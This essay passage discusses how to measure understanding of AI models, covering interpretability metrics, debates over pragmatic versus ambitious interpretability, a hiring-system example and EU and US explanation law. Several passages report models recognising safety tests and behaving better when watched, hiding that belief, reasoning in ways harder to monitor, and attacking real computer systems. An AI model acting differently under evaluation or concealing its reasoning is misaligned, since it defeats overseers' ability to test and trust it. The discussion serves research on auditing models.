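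So far, researchers have applied this measure to sparse autoencoders and, in Goodfire's simulation test, to neurons in a large language model. Goodfire's 73% is for replacing a single neuron. Replacing all of them together could do far more damage, since each simulated neuron would receive slightly wrong inputs from the others. The experiment in which the loss rose by 2.9% involved the whole network, but it removed weak activations and left the strong ones unchanged. It therefore measured how many neurons the model needs rather than how many anyone understands.

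### Compact proofs

Performance kept is an average over the texts that researchers happen to try. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter measure, the length of the shortest proof that guarantees a model's accuracy over all possible inputs of a given kind.

Their networks read a short list of numbers and output the largest. If the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The simplest proof is to run the network on every list and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but the proof is very long, and for a chatbot it would be impossibly long.

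A shorter proof has to use an explanation. Suppose the network assigns more attention to larger numbers and outputs whichever number got the most. A researcher can then check, for each of the 2,016 pairs of a largest number and a smaller rival, that the larger number wins even if the rest of the list interferes as much as possible. If the check fails for a pair, the proof has to count every list with that largest number and that rival as an error, although the network may get most of them right. The proof might therefore guarantee only 90% accuracy for a network that is right 99.9% of the time.

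The explanation can then be measured in two ways, because a better one should allow a shorter proof of the same guarantee or a tighter guarantee from a proof of the same length. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 small networks that differed in their random starting weights. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked, and more faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees.

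They also found a serious obstacle, the worst-case version of the developer's problem with her chain. An explanation usually leaves small errors with no pattern. If each of 100 steps is off by one unit, up or down at random, the errors mostly cancel and the total error is typically about 10 units. A proof can't rely on this cancellation, so it has to allow for an error of 100 units. With enough steps, the guarantee becomes worthless even if the explanation is very good.

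Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the approach to small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and checking the guarantee was three times as fast as trying every case. They got no useful guarantee from the explanations in earlier papers, which suggests that those explanations left out something important. Both applications involve tiny networks and tasks with a definite right answer. It would be hard even to state what a proof about a chatbot should guarantee, because nobody has an exact definition of a good reply.

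### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, proposed a measure in 2024 that does not require a proof. An explanation may assume that leftover errors behave like random noise unless there is some reason to think otherwise. The center calls its way of scoring such explanations surprise accounting. It measures surprise in bits, where an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p). A coin landing heads therefore has a surprise of one bit, and an event with a chance of about one in a thousand has a surprise of ten bits. The score for an explanation is

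total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains once the explanation is given

and lower is better. The first term is there because people could otherwise explain anything by assuming whatever they needed.

Suppose the hiring system's form has ten yes-or-no questions, one of them about career gaps, and the system rejects all 512 possible applications with a gap. If each decision seems as unpredictable as a coin toss, the rejections carry 512 bits of surprise. A developer could explain them by listing the 512 decisions, but the list would contain as much surprise as it removed. She could instead use one fact about the weights, which had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true by luck, to argue that the system usually rejects people with gaps. If this leads her to expect each rejection with 90% probability, about 78 bits remain (512 × log₂(1/0.9)). A fuller explanation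 might use three such facts to show that a gap loses an applicant more points than all the other answers together can gain.

| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 512 | 512 |
| A list of the decisions | 512 | 0 | 512 |
| Gaps usually lead to rejection | 10 | 78 | 88 |
| The full mechanism | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The full mechanism has the lowest total, and the list scores no better than having no explanation. This ranking seems right and matches the earlier verdict on Sam's complete table of decisions. The measure also gives a sensible result for neuron descriptions. A million of them would add a great deal to the first term, so they would improve the score only if they made the model's behaviour much less surprising.

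The result depends on what people would have expected without an explanation. If the hiring system rejects 90% of all applications, 512 rejections carry only about 78 bits of surprise before anything is explained. The full mechanism, at 30 bits, is still worth having, but the vaguer explanation, at 88 bits, is now worse than no explanation. It is much harder to say what someone should have expected beforehand from a chatbot. The center illustrated the method with a small logic circuit, where people can work out every term by hand, and presented the method more as a research goal than as a finished procedure for scoring large models.

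## Whether the criteria should depend on the user and the decision

Someone could know what share of a model's neurons have good descriptions, and how much surprise an explanation removes, without being able to tell April anything useful about her rejection. Those scores would not settle whether the hiring manager knows enough to overrule the system, either. Several philosophers and interpretability researchers think that the criteria should instead fit the person and the decision. The argument for tailoring them goes roughly like this:

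1. People should judge understanding of a model by what it enables someone to do.
2. Different decisions call for different abilities.
3. So whether someone understands a model well enough, or in the right way, depends on the decision they face.

Few people dispute that different decisions require different abilities, but judging understanding by its results has serious critics. The conclusion that the criteria depend on the use can also mean at least three things, which people often confuse.

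### Four people and one rejection

Suppose the hiring system subtracts eight points from any applicant with a career gap of more than a year and adds six points for a project management certificate. April has a fourteen-month gap and no certificate, and she missed an interview by five points.

If April wants to apply again, she needs to know about something she can change, such as the certificate, whose six extra points would have got her in. If she is thinking of contesting the rejection, she also needs to know about things she can't change, such as the gap, especially if she spent those months looking after a baby. An explanation that mentions only changeable factors would help her reapply but mislead her about whether to contest the rejection. She doesn't need to know about the system's internal parts for either decision.

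The manager has to decide whether to interview April anyway. Knowing that the model deducted eight points for her gap helps only if the manager also knows whether people with gaps do the job worse, which depends on the job, not the model. Sam, the auditor, can't infer much from April's case. He has to find out how often the deduction keeps women and men from getting an interview, and whether those rates will stay the same next year. If the company starts advertising to parents who are returning to work, the rates could change even though the model hasn't. The developer needs to find what in the model produces the deduction and foresee what else will change if she removes it, and she doesn't need to know about April to do either.

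| Person | Decision | Main ability | Target | How well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Contest, reapply or give up | Assessing the output, or finding a change that would alter it | One output | Roughly, but without missing the factor that matters |
| Hiring manager | Follow or overrule the ranking | Assessing outputs | Single rankings and common types of error | Well enough to do better than following every ranking |
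| Sam | Certify the system or not | Assessing rates and predicting them | Behaviour towards whole groups, including future applicants | Well enough to stake a certificate on it |
| Developer | Whether and where to change the system | Intervening, with side effects predicted | An internal part or the training | Precisely enough to leave other applicants alone |

How sure people need to be also varies, even when they have the same evidence. Suppose the evidence leaves a 20% chance that the system discriminates against women. Contesting the rejection would cost April £200, and she would win £4,000 if the system does discriminate, so she should contest it if the chance is above 5%. Sam thinks that certifying an unfair system would be nine times as bad as refusing to certify a fair one. If p is the chance of discrimination, he should certify only if 9p < 1 − p, or p is below 10%. Scrapping the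 system would cost the company £100,000, while keeping one that discriminates would cost it £250,000, so it should scrap the system only if the chance is above 40%.

A 20% chance is therefore enough for April to contest and for Sam to withhold his certificate, but not for the company to scrap the system. The company should probably still pay for a closer look. All three could have the same understanding of how the system works. They need different levels of certainty because their mistakes have different consequences, as with the doctors who decided which scans to send to a specialist.

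### Judging understanding by its results

Páez holds that an explanation gives people understanding if they can use it successfully, even if it is a simplification that nobody believes. Interpretability researchers have arrived at a similar standard, largely because they feared that much of their work made no difference. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) already justified studying a network's mechanisms by what it would help people do, such as control and monitor models.

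Orgad and colleagues judge research by the actions it makes possible. They count an action only if it serves a purpose outside interpretability and people would not have taken it without the research. They grade findings by how precisely they specify an action and how well it has been tested. "This could help make hiring fairer" would score low on both, while exact instructions for removing the deduction for career gaps, with results from real applications, would score high. Their complaint about the field seems to have some basis, since 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on this subject were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

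Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had reached a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team ultimately wants artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to turn out well for people. Nobody can test methods on models that don't exist yet, so the team recommends measuring progress on "proxy tasks", which are tasks with a clear result that researchers can try on today's models. It also recommends starting with the simplest method, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing a more complicated one only when that fails.

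The team's experience with sparse autoencoders helps explain the change. For much of 2024, it measured how closely these tools could reconstruct a network's activity. The scores improved, but the team could not say what a better score would allow anyone to do. It learned more by trying the tools on tasks. It had expected a detector built from interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false. The tools did help researchers find things they had not been looking for, such as internal signs of whether a model has learned facts about a particular person or place.

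The team's main example of success is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored 0% on Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. The researchers derived a steering pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts and used it to suppress this recognition, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. A release committee would want to know that, and the researchers learned it with a highly incomplete understanding of the model.

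This is a good argument for a research policy but a much weaker argument about what understanding is. Nanda's team itself describes the key result as "an application, not about understanding". As with retraining by trial and error, good results are evidence of understanding only if they would have been hard to get without it.

Some of the team's proxy tasks meet this condition. One is to find a planted objective, as Anthropic asked its four teams to do. Another is to find the smallest change to a prompt that will have a predicted effect, such as stopping the model from deceiving people. The team says that when a project aims to understand something, the task can simply be to test a prediction that could turn out wrong. A researcher who did well on many such tasks would have a decent claim to understand the model, whereas steering it successfully would not show that much.

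On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The company's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic science.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read their output may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have attacked real computer systems. These are good reasons to change what the team works on next year, but only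 weak evidence against complete understanding as a goal, because a goal can still be worth pursuing when other work is more urgent.

### The case for curiosity

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) recounts how Bau responded to Nanda's team at a workshop by telling the story of glassmaking in Venice. According to Orgad and colleagues' summary, Bau thinks researchers should follow their curiosity because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful.

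The discovery of "induction heads" is a good example. These parts of a language model find the last place the current word appeared and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. If "Harry Potter" occurs early in a text, they help the model to write "Potter" after the next "Harry". Researchers described them while studying how language models work, and the designers of Mamba, a different kind of language model, later drew on the idea. Chris Potts, who was unimpressed by Goodfire's essay, defends the field in general in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) and gives more examples. In 2013, two researchers developed a way to see what an image-recognition network was responding to, and used it to find a design that beat the best existing ones.

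A list of successes can't show how often curiosity leads to something useful, because nobody keeps a list of the findings that didn't. But it is enough to refute the claim Potts was answering, that interpretability has never improved a model.

Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau. They want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible, without requiring every finding to be useful straight away. Nanda's team also leaves room for exploration, but wants researchers to limit the time they spend on it (the team itself aims for two weeks at a time) and then test what they find on a task. Induction heads could have passed such a test long before anyone used them to design a model. A researcher who thinks she has found induction heads can predict that the model will correctly continue a random string of words when the string appears a second time, and that it will do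 much worse if she removes those heads.

Bau's point is fairly easy to accommodate as an argument about how to run a research team. It is harder to reconcile with tailoring the criteria to the decision, because people can only do that for decisions they already know about. In 2020, a company might have asked whether it understood a language model well enough to let the model finish people's emails. That question would have given nobody a reason to find out whether models can tell when they are being tested. Some understanding is therefore worth having even if it serves no present decision, though it is hard to say how much time and money people should put into it.

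### The case for complete explanations

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* contrasts pragmatic interpretability with "ambitious" interpretability, which tries to understand neural networks fully from the bottom up. It argues that both get something important right but also miss something. The researcher Leo Gao has defended ambitious interpretability. In a discussion titled *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, one participant suggests that ambitious work might one day produce guarantees, such as that a model is honestly reporting its beliefs, and doubts that pragmatic work could do anything comparable.

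One reason to think the criteria should depend on the decision is that ruling out a mechanism takes more understanding than finding one. To show that the hiring system penalises career gaps, the developer has to find only one mechanism that does it. To show that nothing in the system penalises them, she has to either account for every part, because any part she skipped might do it, or try every possible application, which is feasible only for a very small system. The release committee mostly wants assurances that something is absent, such as a hidden tendency to deceive, which partial understanding can reveal but can't rule out.

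Nanda's team doesn't deny that a complete explanation would be valuable or rule out that somebody will find one, but it thinks the goal is still far out of reach. Networks often compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret, and models now work over many steps with outside tools, which makes their behaviour much more complicated. Cammarata is more hopeful. If neurons are as clean as he believes, researchers can study a network directly instead of untangling it first, and AI agents can run large numbers of experiments.

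The two sides also disagree about how to measure progress before anyone has a complete explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team says that people should judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, like everything else, and not by how closely it reconstructs a network. That would be unfair if explanations become useful only when they are nearly complete. But nobody has a good way to measure how complete an explanation of a large network is, and until somebody does, it seems reasonable to ask for some results along the way.

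A post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a subtler objection. Methods that try to explain a model carry extra overhead, yet researchers compare them with methods that don't try to explain it, such as a well-written prompt. Researchers then keep the methods that did well in the comparison, whether or not they produced any understanding. AxBench, which compared steering with prompting, is one example. The danger seems real, but researchers could reduce it by also recording whether a method let them predict its effects. A method that explains a lot and controls little would then at least show up in the results.

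The post's example is Anthropic's "natural language autoencoder". One copy of a language model turns the model's internal activity into a written description, and another copy tries to recover the activity from the description alone. According to the post, people can't trace which part of the activity led to a description, and the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. But it also reports that AI agents with the tool did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported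 these findings with independent methods, as auditors should when they can't take the descriptions at face value.

### What different people need

Natural language autoencoders also illustrate how much a tool's usefulness depends on the decision. They helped agents investigate a misaligned model, but when Karvonen and colleagues tried tools that read a model's activity, these did not help predict how edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. The two studies share three researchers, so the difference probably isn't due to rival teams favouring their own methods. An auditor looking for leads might sensibly use a tool that a developer should not use for forecasts.

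Several frameworks try to set out who needs what. Orgad and colleagues divide the audience for interpretability into five groups:

| Audience | Example of what they do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Choose training data, or add and remove behaviours | Analysis of training examples, and ways to change behaviour |
| Engineers who put a model to use | Fix failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
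| Experts in the subject, such as doctors | Check the model's reasoning and adjust how they work | Explanations in the terms of their field |
| End users | Accept or override an output | A general reason in plain terms, and controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules | Summaries of the whole system |

April isn't in the table, because she doesn't use the hiring system. Orgad and colleagues do mention a separate line of research on helping people in her position, such as rejected loan applicants, get a different result next time. A summary written by the company would be of limited use to Sam, whose job is to check what the company says.

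Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want from Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, do include people affected by a system, along with its users, developers, deployers and regulators. In their account, an explanation should lead to understanding, which should then help people get what they want from the system. Either step can fail. April may not understand the company's letter, or she may understand it and be no closer to fair treatment. A company that only tests whether people understand its letters would miss the second problem.

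In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), the philosopher Carlos Zednik sorts people's needs by whether they ask what a system does, why it does it, how it does it, or where in the system this happens. People affected by a decision will typically ask why, in the sense of which facts about them the output reflects. Developers will more often ask how and where, because they may have to repair something. An accurate answer can therefore be useless to the person who receives it. For example, if April asks why the system produced the deduction and the developer tells her which neurons were responsible, the developer has answered a question about where.

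Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, start from the reasons people want a system to be intelligible. They conclude that different people and uses call for different types of intelligibility, and that there is no single property everyone wants.

*Forms of Understanding of XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier et al., 2023) distinguishes comprehending something from being able to act on it, which it calls "enabledness". The distinction applies to all of these groups, and each kind of understanding can be shallow or deep. April might comprehend that the gap lowered her score by eight points but not know how to challenge the decision. Or she might follow a consultant's advice to get the certificate without comprehending why it helps. If she only wants an interview, being able to act may be enough, but to contest the decision she will probably need both, because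 she has to say what was wrong with it.

A test of whether April can act should also separate what she knows from what her circumstances allow. If she knows what to say but the company has no complaints procedure, she can't contest the decision, and a better explanation wouldn't help. She doesn't seem to understand the system any less well than an applicant who knows as much at a company with a complaints procedure.

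Most of these frameworks sort needs mainly by role. This is convenient because a company can write one explanation for applicants and another for auditors, but it can't interview every applicant about their plans. However, April has one role and faces several decisions that call for different facts. In a small firm, one person may be both the manager and the developer. A role is therefore best treated as a first guess about which decisions someone faces.

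### What exactly varies

Suppose the manager usually knows when to overrule the ranking but doesn't know how the system computes it. The manager claims to understand the system, and the developer disagrees. Their disagreement has three possible interpretations, and the argument for tailoring the criteria supports some more than others.

There may be several kinds of understanding. The manager would have a practical kind and the developer a mechanical kind, and neither would be a lesser version of the other. Zhou and Danks make a similar claim about intelligibility.

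Another view is that there is only one kind of understanding, but the standard for the word "understands" depends on context, as it does for "tall". A man who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player. On this view, "the manager understands the system" can be true when said in a meeting of managers and false when said in a meeting of engineers.

Understanding and the threshold may also both be fixed. There would then be one right answer about whether the manager understands the system, and the decision would affect only whether the manager's understanding is enough.

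Philosophers of understanding have defended combinations of these views. In *Understanding Phenomena* (2015), Christoph Kelp measures understanding on a fixed scale, by how close someone comes to complete and fully connected knowledge of a subject. The threshold for simply "understanding" the subject varies with the context, because the person must be close enough to do the tasks that matter there. Daniel Wilkenfeld builds the context into the definition. In his 2013 account, a claim that someone understands a thing is true only if their mental representation of it can support inferences or actions that are good enough by the standards of the context in which the claim is made.

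In *What's the Point of Knowledge?* (2019), Michael Hannon suggests that the purpose of the concept of understanding is to pick out good explainers. If he is right, the manager doesn't count as understanding the system unless they can explain it, even if they overrule it well. His view may also favour a fairly stable threshold. People often recommend an explainer to a colleague without knowing what the colleague will ask, so the word "understand" would be of little help if its standard changed with every question.

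The example of the engineer who could trace how a model classified a scan and the radiologist who could see that the classification was wrong fits Kelp's account, so it doesn't prove that there are several kinds of understanding. Each could do something the other could not because they knew different things about the model, but they could still be equally far from complete knowledge of it. Which of them is better placed to make a particular decision would depend on what that decision requires them to know.

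The argument for tailoring supports only the claim that what is sufficient varies with the decision. That claim is about how people use a word, so it needs evidence from what they say. It fits Beisbart and Räz's view that whether a question has been properly answered is a matter of fact. To conclude that there are several kinds of understanding, one would also have to show that understanding consists of abilities rather than merely producing them, and Sam's AI assistant was a problem for the view that it consists of abilities.

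If a company says "we understand our model", its engineers may mean that they can fix most faults, while the public takes the claim to mean that nothing dangerous is hidden in the model. Both may be using "understand" correctly. The company would mislead fewer people if it said what it can and can't do, for example that it can predict how the model treats career gaps but can't rule out that the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

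### When the company chooses the criterion

Tailoring the criteria to a purpose gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the purpose. A company could say that its hiring system exists to help managers draw up shortlists, and test whether managers understand it well enough for that. It could then announce that the system is sufficiently understood, without anyone having checked whether April could tell that it had treated her unfairly.

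Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that when people demand an explanation, the person giving it and the person receiving it often have opposed interests. The methods for explaining an opaque model's outputs leave many choices open, and in realistic cases there is often no single correct explanation to check the results against. A company can therefore choose the explanation that suits it, and the recipient has no basis for challenging it.

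The company would not even have to lie to April. It could truthfully tell her that she would have got an interview if she had held a certificate in project management, or if she had not taken fourteen months off. Both explanations are faithful to the system, but a company that fears a complaint will send her the one about the certificate. If the criterion is that an explanation must be accurate and help the applicant succeed next time, that explanation fully meets it.

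One safeguard is to let April enter altered applications and see the results. She could then remove the gap and see her score rise by eight points. But applicants have a conflict of interest too, and if they can try as many versions as they like, they will also discover that "led" scores better than "worked on". It may be better to give this access to Sam, or to somebody else who acts for applicants and isn't competing for the job. Bordt and colleagues think other mechanisms can often achieve the purpose of an explanation better, and testing the system directly seems to be one of them.

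Who sets the criterion and when also matters. If Sam, or a body that represents applicants, chooses it before anyone has seen the results, the company can't pick whichever test it passed. The list of users should include everyone who has to make a decision because of the system, whether or not they are its customers. These safeguards depend on independence that an auditor may not have. Anthropic, for instance, could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report, though it didn't.

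### When people ask for the wrong thing

Letting users choose the criterion would avoid that problem, but people often don't know what they need. April might ask how to improve the wording of her résumé when the gap determined the outcome and the wording made no difference. She can't ask about the gap if she has no reason to suspect it. Users are also likely to prefer explanations that make them feel they understand, and that feeling is a poor guide to whether they do.

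It is better to start with the decision than to ask applicants what they would like to know. A tester can work out which facts would change what a sensible person in April's position did, and then check whether the explanation conveys them. Suppose an experimental system rejects 100 volunteers, discriminating against 50 of them, and each volunteer receives an explanation. If 40 of those 50 decide to contest the decision and only 5 of the others do, the explanations are helping volunteers tell whether they have grounds to contest it. If 30 in each group contest it, the explanations are not helping with that, even if every volunteer says that the explanation was clear.

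This works only for facts the tester has thought of, and with the pneumonia model, nobody would have known to ask about asthma. So people should also spend some time examining a model without a particular question in mind. Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for this than for most of the tasks where their results disappointed Nanda's team.

### When the use changes

A criterion that suits one use may not suit another. Suppose the company has to make redundancies and a director suggests ranking the staff with the hiring system, which Sam has certified only as fair to applicants. The system would treat parental leave as a career gap and take eight points off each employee who is away looking after a child. The model and Sam's evidence are unchanged, but that evidence doesn't show whether the system is fair to use for redundancies.

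A test can also stop measuring what it used to measure while its use stays the same. Nanda's team warns that researchers who focus on a proxy task may do well on it without making progress on the real problem. Its example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on easy cases but miss every strategic lie. The review *balancing rigor and utility* objects that the team tells researchers to challenge their own proxies but doesn't say when, how or by whom.

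Anthropic's tests worked on earlier models but stopped working on Sonnet 4.5, which was better at recognising them. The researchers became suspicious because a score of 0% seemed implausibly good. If the rate had fallen only from, say, 10% to 6%, they might have taken it for ordinary progress. It would be safer to check each important test from time to time with a method that fails in different ways than to rely on suspicion. Somebody who gains nothing from a good result should do the checking.

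The simplest safeguard against changes of use is to state the use in the claim. Sam's certificate could say that the system is understood well enough to rank applicants for office jobs, and that the certificate lapses if the company retrains the system, applies it to other people or bases another kind of decision on it. Using the system to decide redundancies would then require a new audit. This works for a hiring system because the company knows what it is using the system for. A company that offers a chatbot through its own website can at least watch how people use it, and withdraw it if they start to rely on it for something nobody has tested. If the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, it can do neither, so before release it would need to understand the model well enough for uses it can't list.

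## What the law requires people to understand

Some laws already include criteria for understanding. In the European Union (EU), companies will have to enable certain staff to understand an AI system, and people can demand an explanation of some decisions about them. In the United States, lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. For each rule, one can ask who has to understand what, and what they should then be able to do.

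Suppose April's company is in Austria and bought its hiring system from a supplier. Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier is the "provider" and the company is the "deployer". Recruitment systems are "high-risk" because employment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III.

### What the manager should be able to do

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* covers what the provider must tell the company. The system has to be transparent enough for the company to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must come with instructions that give its purpose, its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect how accurate it is. "When appropriate", they must also include how well it performs for particular groups of people. A manager who has read the instructions should not mistake the "0.7" beside April's name for her chance of doing the job well.

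The European Commission's text of *Article 14* concerns the people who oversee the system while it is in use. It lists five things the provider must enable them to do:

| What the overseer should be able to do | Closest ability | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it | Assessing the whole system | Know that it handles unusual careers badly, and notice if the rankings suddenly change |
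| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | None of the six groups, since this concerns the manager's own habits | Remember that a ranking is easy to follow without thinking |
| Interpret the output correctly | Recognising | Read "0.7" correctly |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Intervening in one decision | Invite April although she ranks tenth |
| Interrupt or stop the system | Intervening in the system | Switch it off when it develops a fault |

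Being able to override a ranking helps only if the manager can tell when to do it. Understanding the system's limitations comes closest to that ability, but a manager can know in general where the system is weak and still not notice that it is wrong about April. Awareness of over-reliance may not help much either, because people can know they tend to rely too much on a system and still do so.

Speith and colleagues criticised the draft of Article 14 for appealing to "sufficient understanding" regardless of who needs it and why. The final text partly addresses this criticism. It identifies the overseer as the person who needs to understand the system, limits what they must understand to its "relevant" capacities and limitations, and says the oversight measures should be "appropriate and proportionate". It still doesn't specify how well the overseer must understand those capacities and limitations.

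Herrmann distinguishes between rejecting a system's decision, changing the data or thresholds behind it, and changing them just to see what happens. Article 14 provides for rejecting decisions but doesn't explicitly require a way to experiment. That seems a missed opportunity, since a manager could learn a lot about the system by running altered applications through it.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the company must choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority". But the provider only has to make understanding possible, so it may have met its obligations under the Act even if the manager never opens the instructions. These articles also don't explicitly require the provider to know how the system works inside. It could apparently sell a neural network that nobody can understand, as long as it had tested the network well and described its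 limits honestly.

### What April can ask for

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, April herself can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when a company uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

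The company might reply that the system ranked April tenth, that the manager invited the top five, and that the main elements of the decision were her experience, qualifications and employment history. That reply could be true and still not tell her that the gap lowered her score by eight points. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the definition of the right to an explanation in EU data protection law also applies to the AI Act. If so, the company would probably have to tell her more.

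The company may not know any more, though. Article 13 requires the provider to describe how the system can help explain its output, but only "where applicable". The company could therefore owe April an explanation that the provider never equipped it to give.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26. They will apply to recruitment and the other uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI covered by certain EU product-safety laws from 2 August 2028. The duty to tell April that the company used such a system is in Article 26, so it is postponed too.

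Article 86 is in a different chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, so April has formally had a right to an explanation since then. Austria's social ministry includes a template for requesting one in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025).

It is doubtful that she can use the right. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date of December 2027, the amended Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. (Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Every hiring system in use today was on the market before that date, so on a literal reading no private employer has to answer April's request yet. But that reading would also excuse these employers from the duty to support AI literacy, which has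 applied since February 2025, so a court might prefer a narrower one.

The literacy duty, the main AI Act rule about understanding that ordinary employers face now, requires companies to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who use AI systems. *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a guide by the law firm Reed Smith, lists the duty among the rules that authorities could begin to enforce in August. But the European Parliament and Council added in July that companies need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", partly to reduce the burden on small firms. An employer could apparently comply by sending the manager on a suitable course, even if the manager learned nothing.

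### The refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The firm gave her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not explain enough. The firm told her nothing more, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

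The information the firm had given CK also seemed to be false. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, it showed her credit standing to be very good. Anyone who believed it would have wrongly predicted that she would get the contract.

An expert appointed by that court wanted the firm to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

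The CJEU, by contrast, held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough, but the firm could not refuse to explain because its process was complicated. CK had to be able to understand which of her data it had used. The judges added that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

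The judges reasoned from what CK needed to do. The GDPR gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions, and they can't use that right properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. This is close to the philosophical argument for fitting criteria to decisions. The judges also compared translations of the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions suggest usefulness, the Romanian one suggests relevance, and the English and German ones can also suggest that the information is understandable. The judges treated these senses as complementary, so an explanation that is clear but useless would presumably not meet the requirement.

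The expert and the judges were solving different problems. With the formula and a year of scores, a statistician could have checked whether the firm was telling the truth, but CK might have understood none of that material. She could follow a short explanation but could not check it. The Court's answer on trade secrets helps because it lets a regulator or court with access to experts examine the details even if CK never sees them. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't exclude trade secrets as a general rule, as an Austrian law did.

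The ruling would also make it harder for the company to tell April only about the missing certificate, because she has to be able to see that it used her career gap too. But the company could list the gap among thirty other items and give the certificate as its example of what would have changed the result.

### When a person makes the final decision

April can rely on this ruling only if her rejection counts as an automated decision, which is uncertain because a manager chose whom to interview. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier case, SCHUFA, in which the Court held that a score can count as the decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. April has a good argument if the manager simply invites the top five, but probably not if the manager reads every application and often departs from the ranking.

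So April's right to an explanation under the GDPR gets weaker as the manager does the overseer's job better. Article 86 should eventually fill this gap, because it also covers decisions people make based on a system's output.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US rule for lenders is older and more modest. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is an acceptable reason. An applicant given this reason knows which record to check for mistakes, but not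 whether another six months in the job would be enough. Following the EU judges' suggestion about different data would give the applicant that information.

The lender also has to work out which reasons were the principal ones. The commentary accepts two methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 60:

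| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Length of employment | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 22 | 23 |
| Total | 40 | 61 | 65 |

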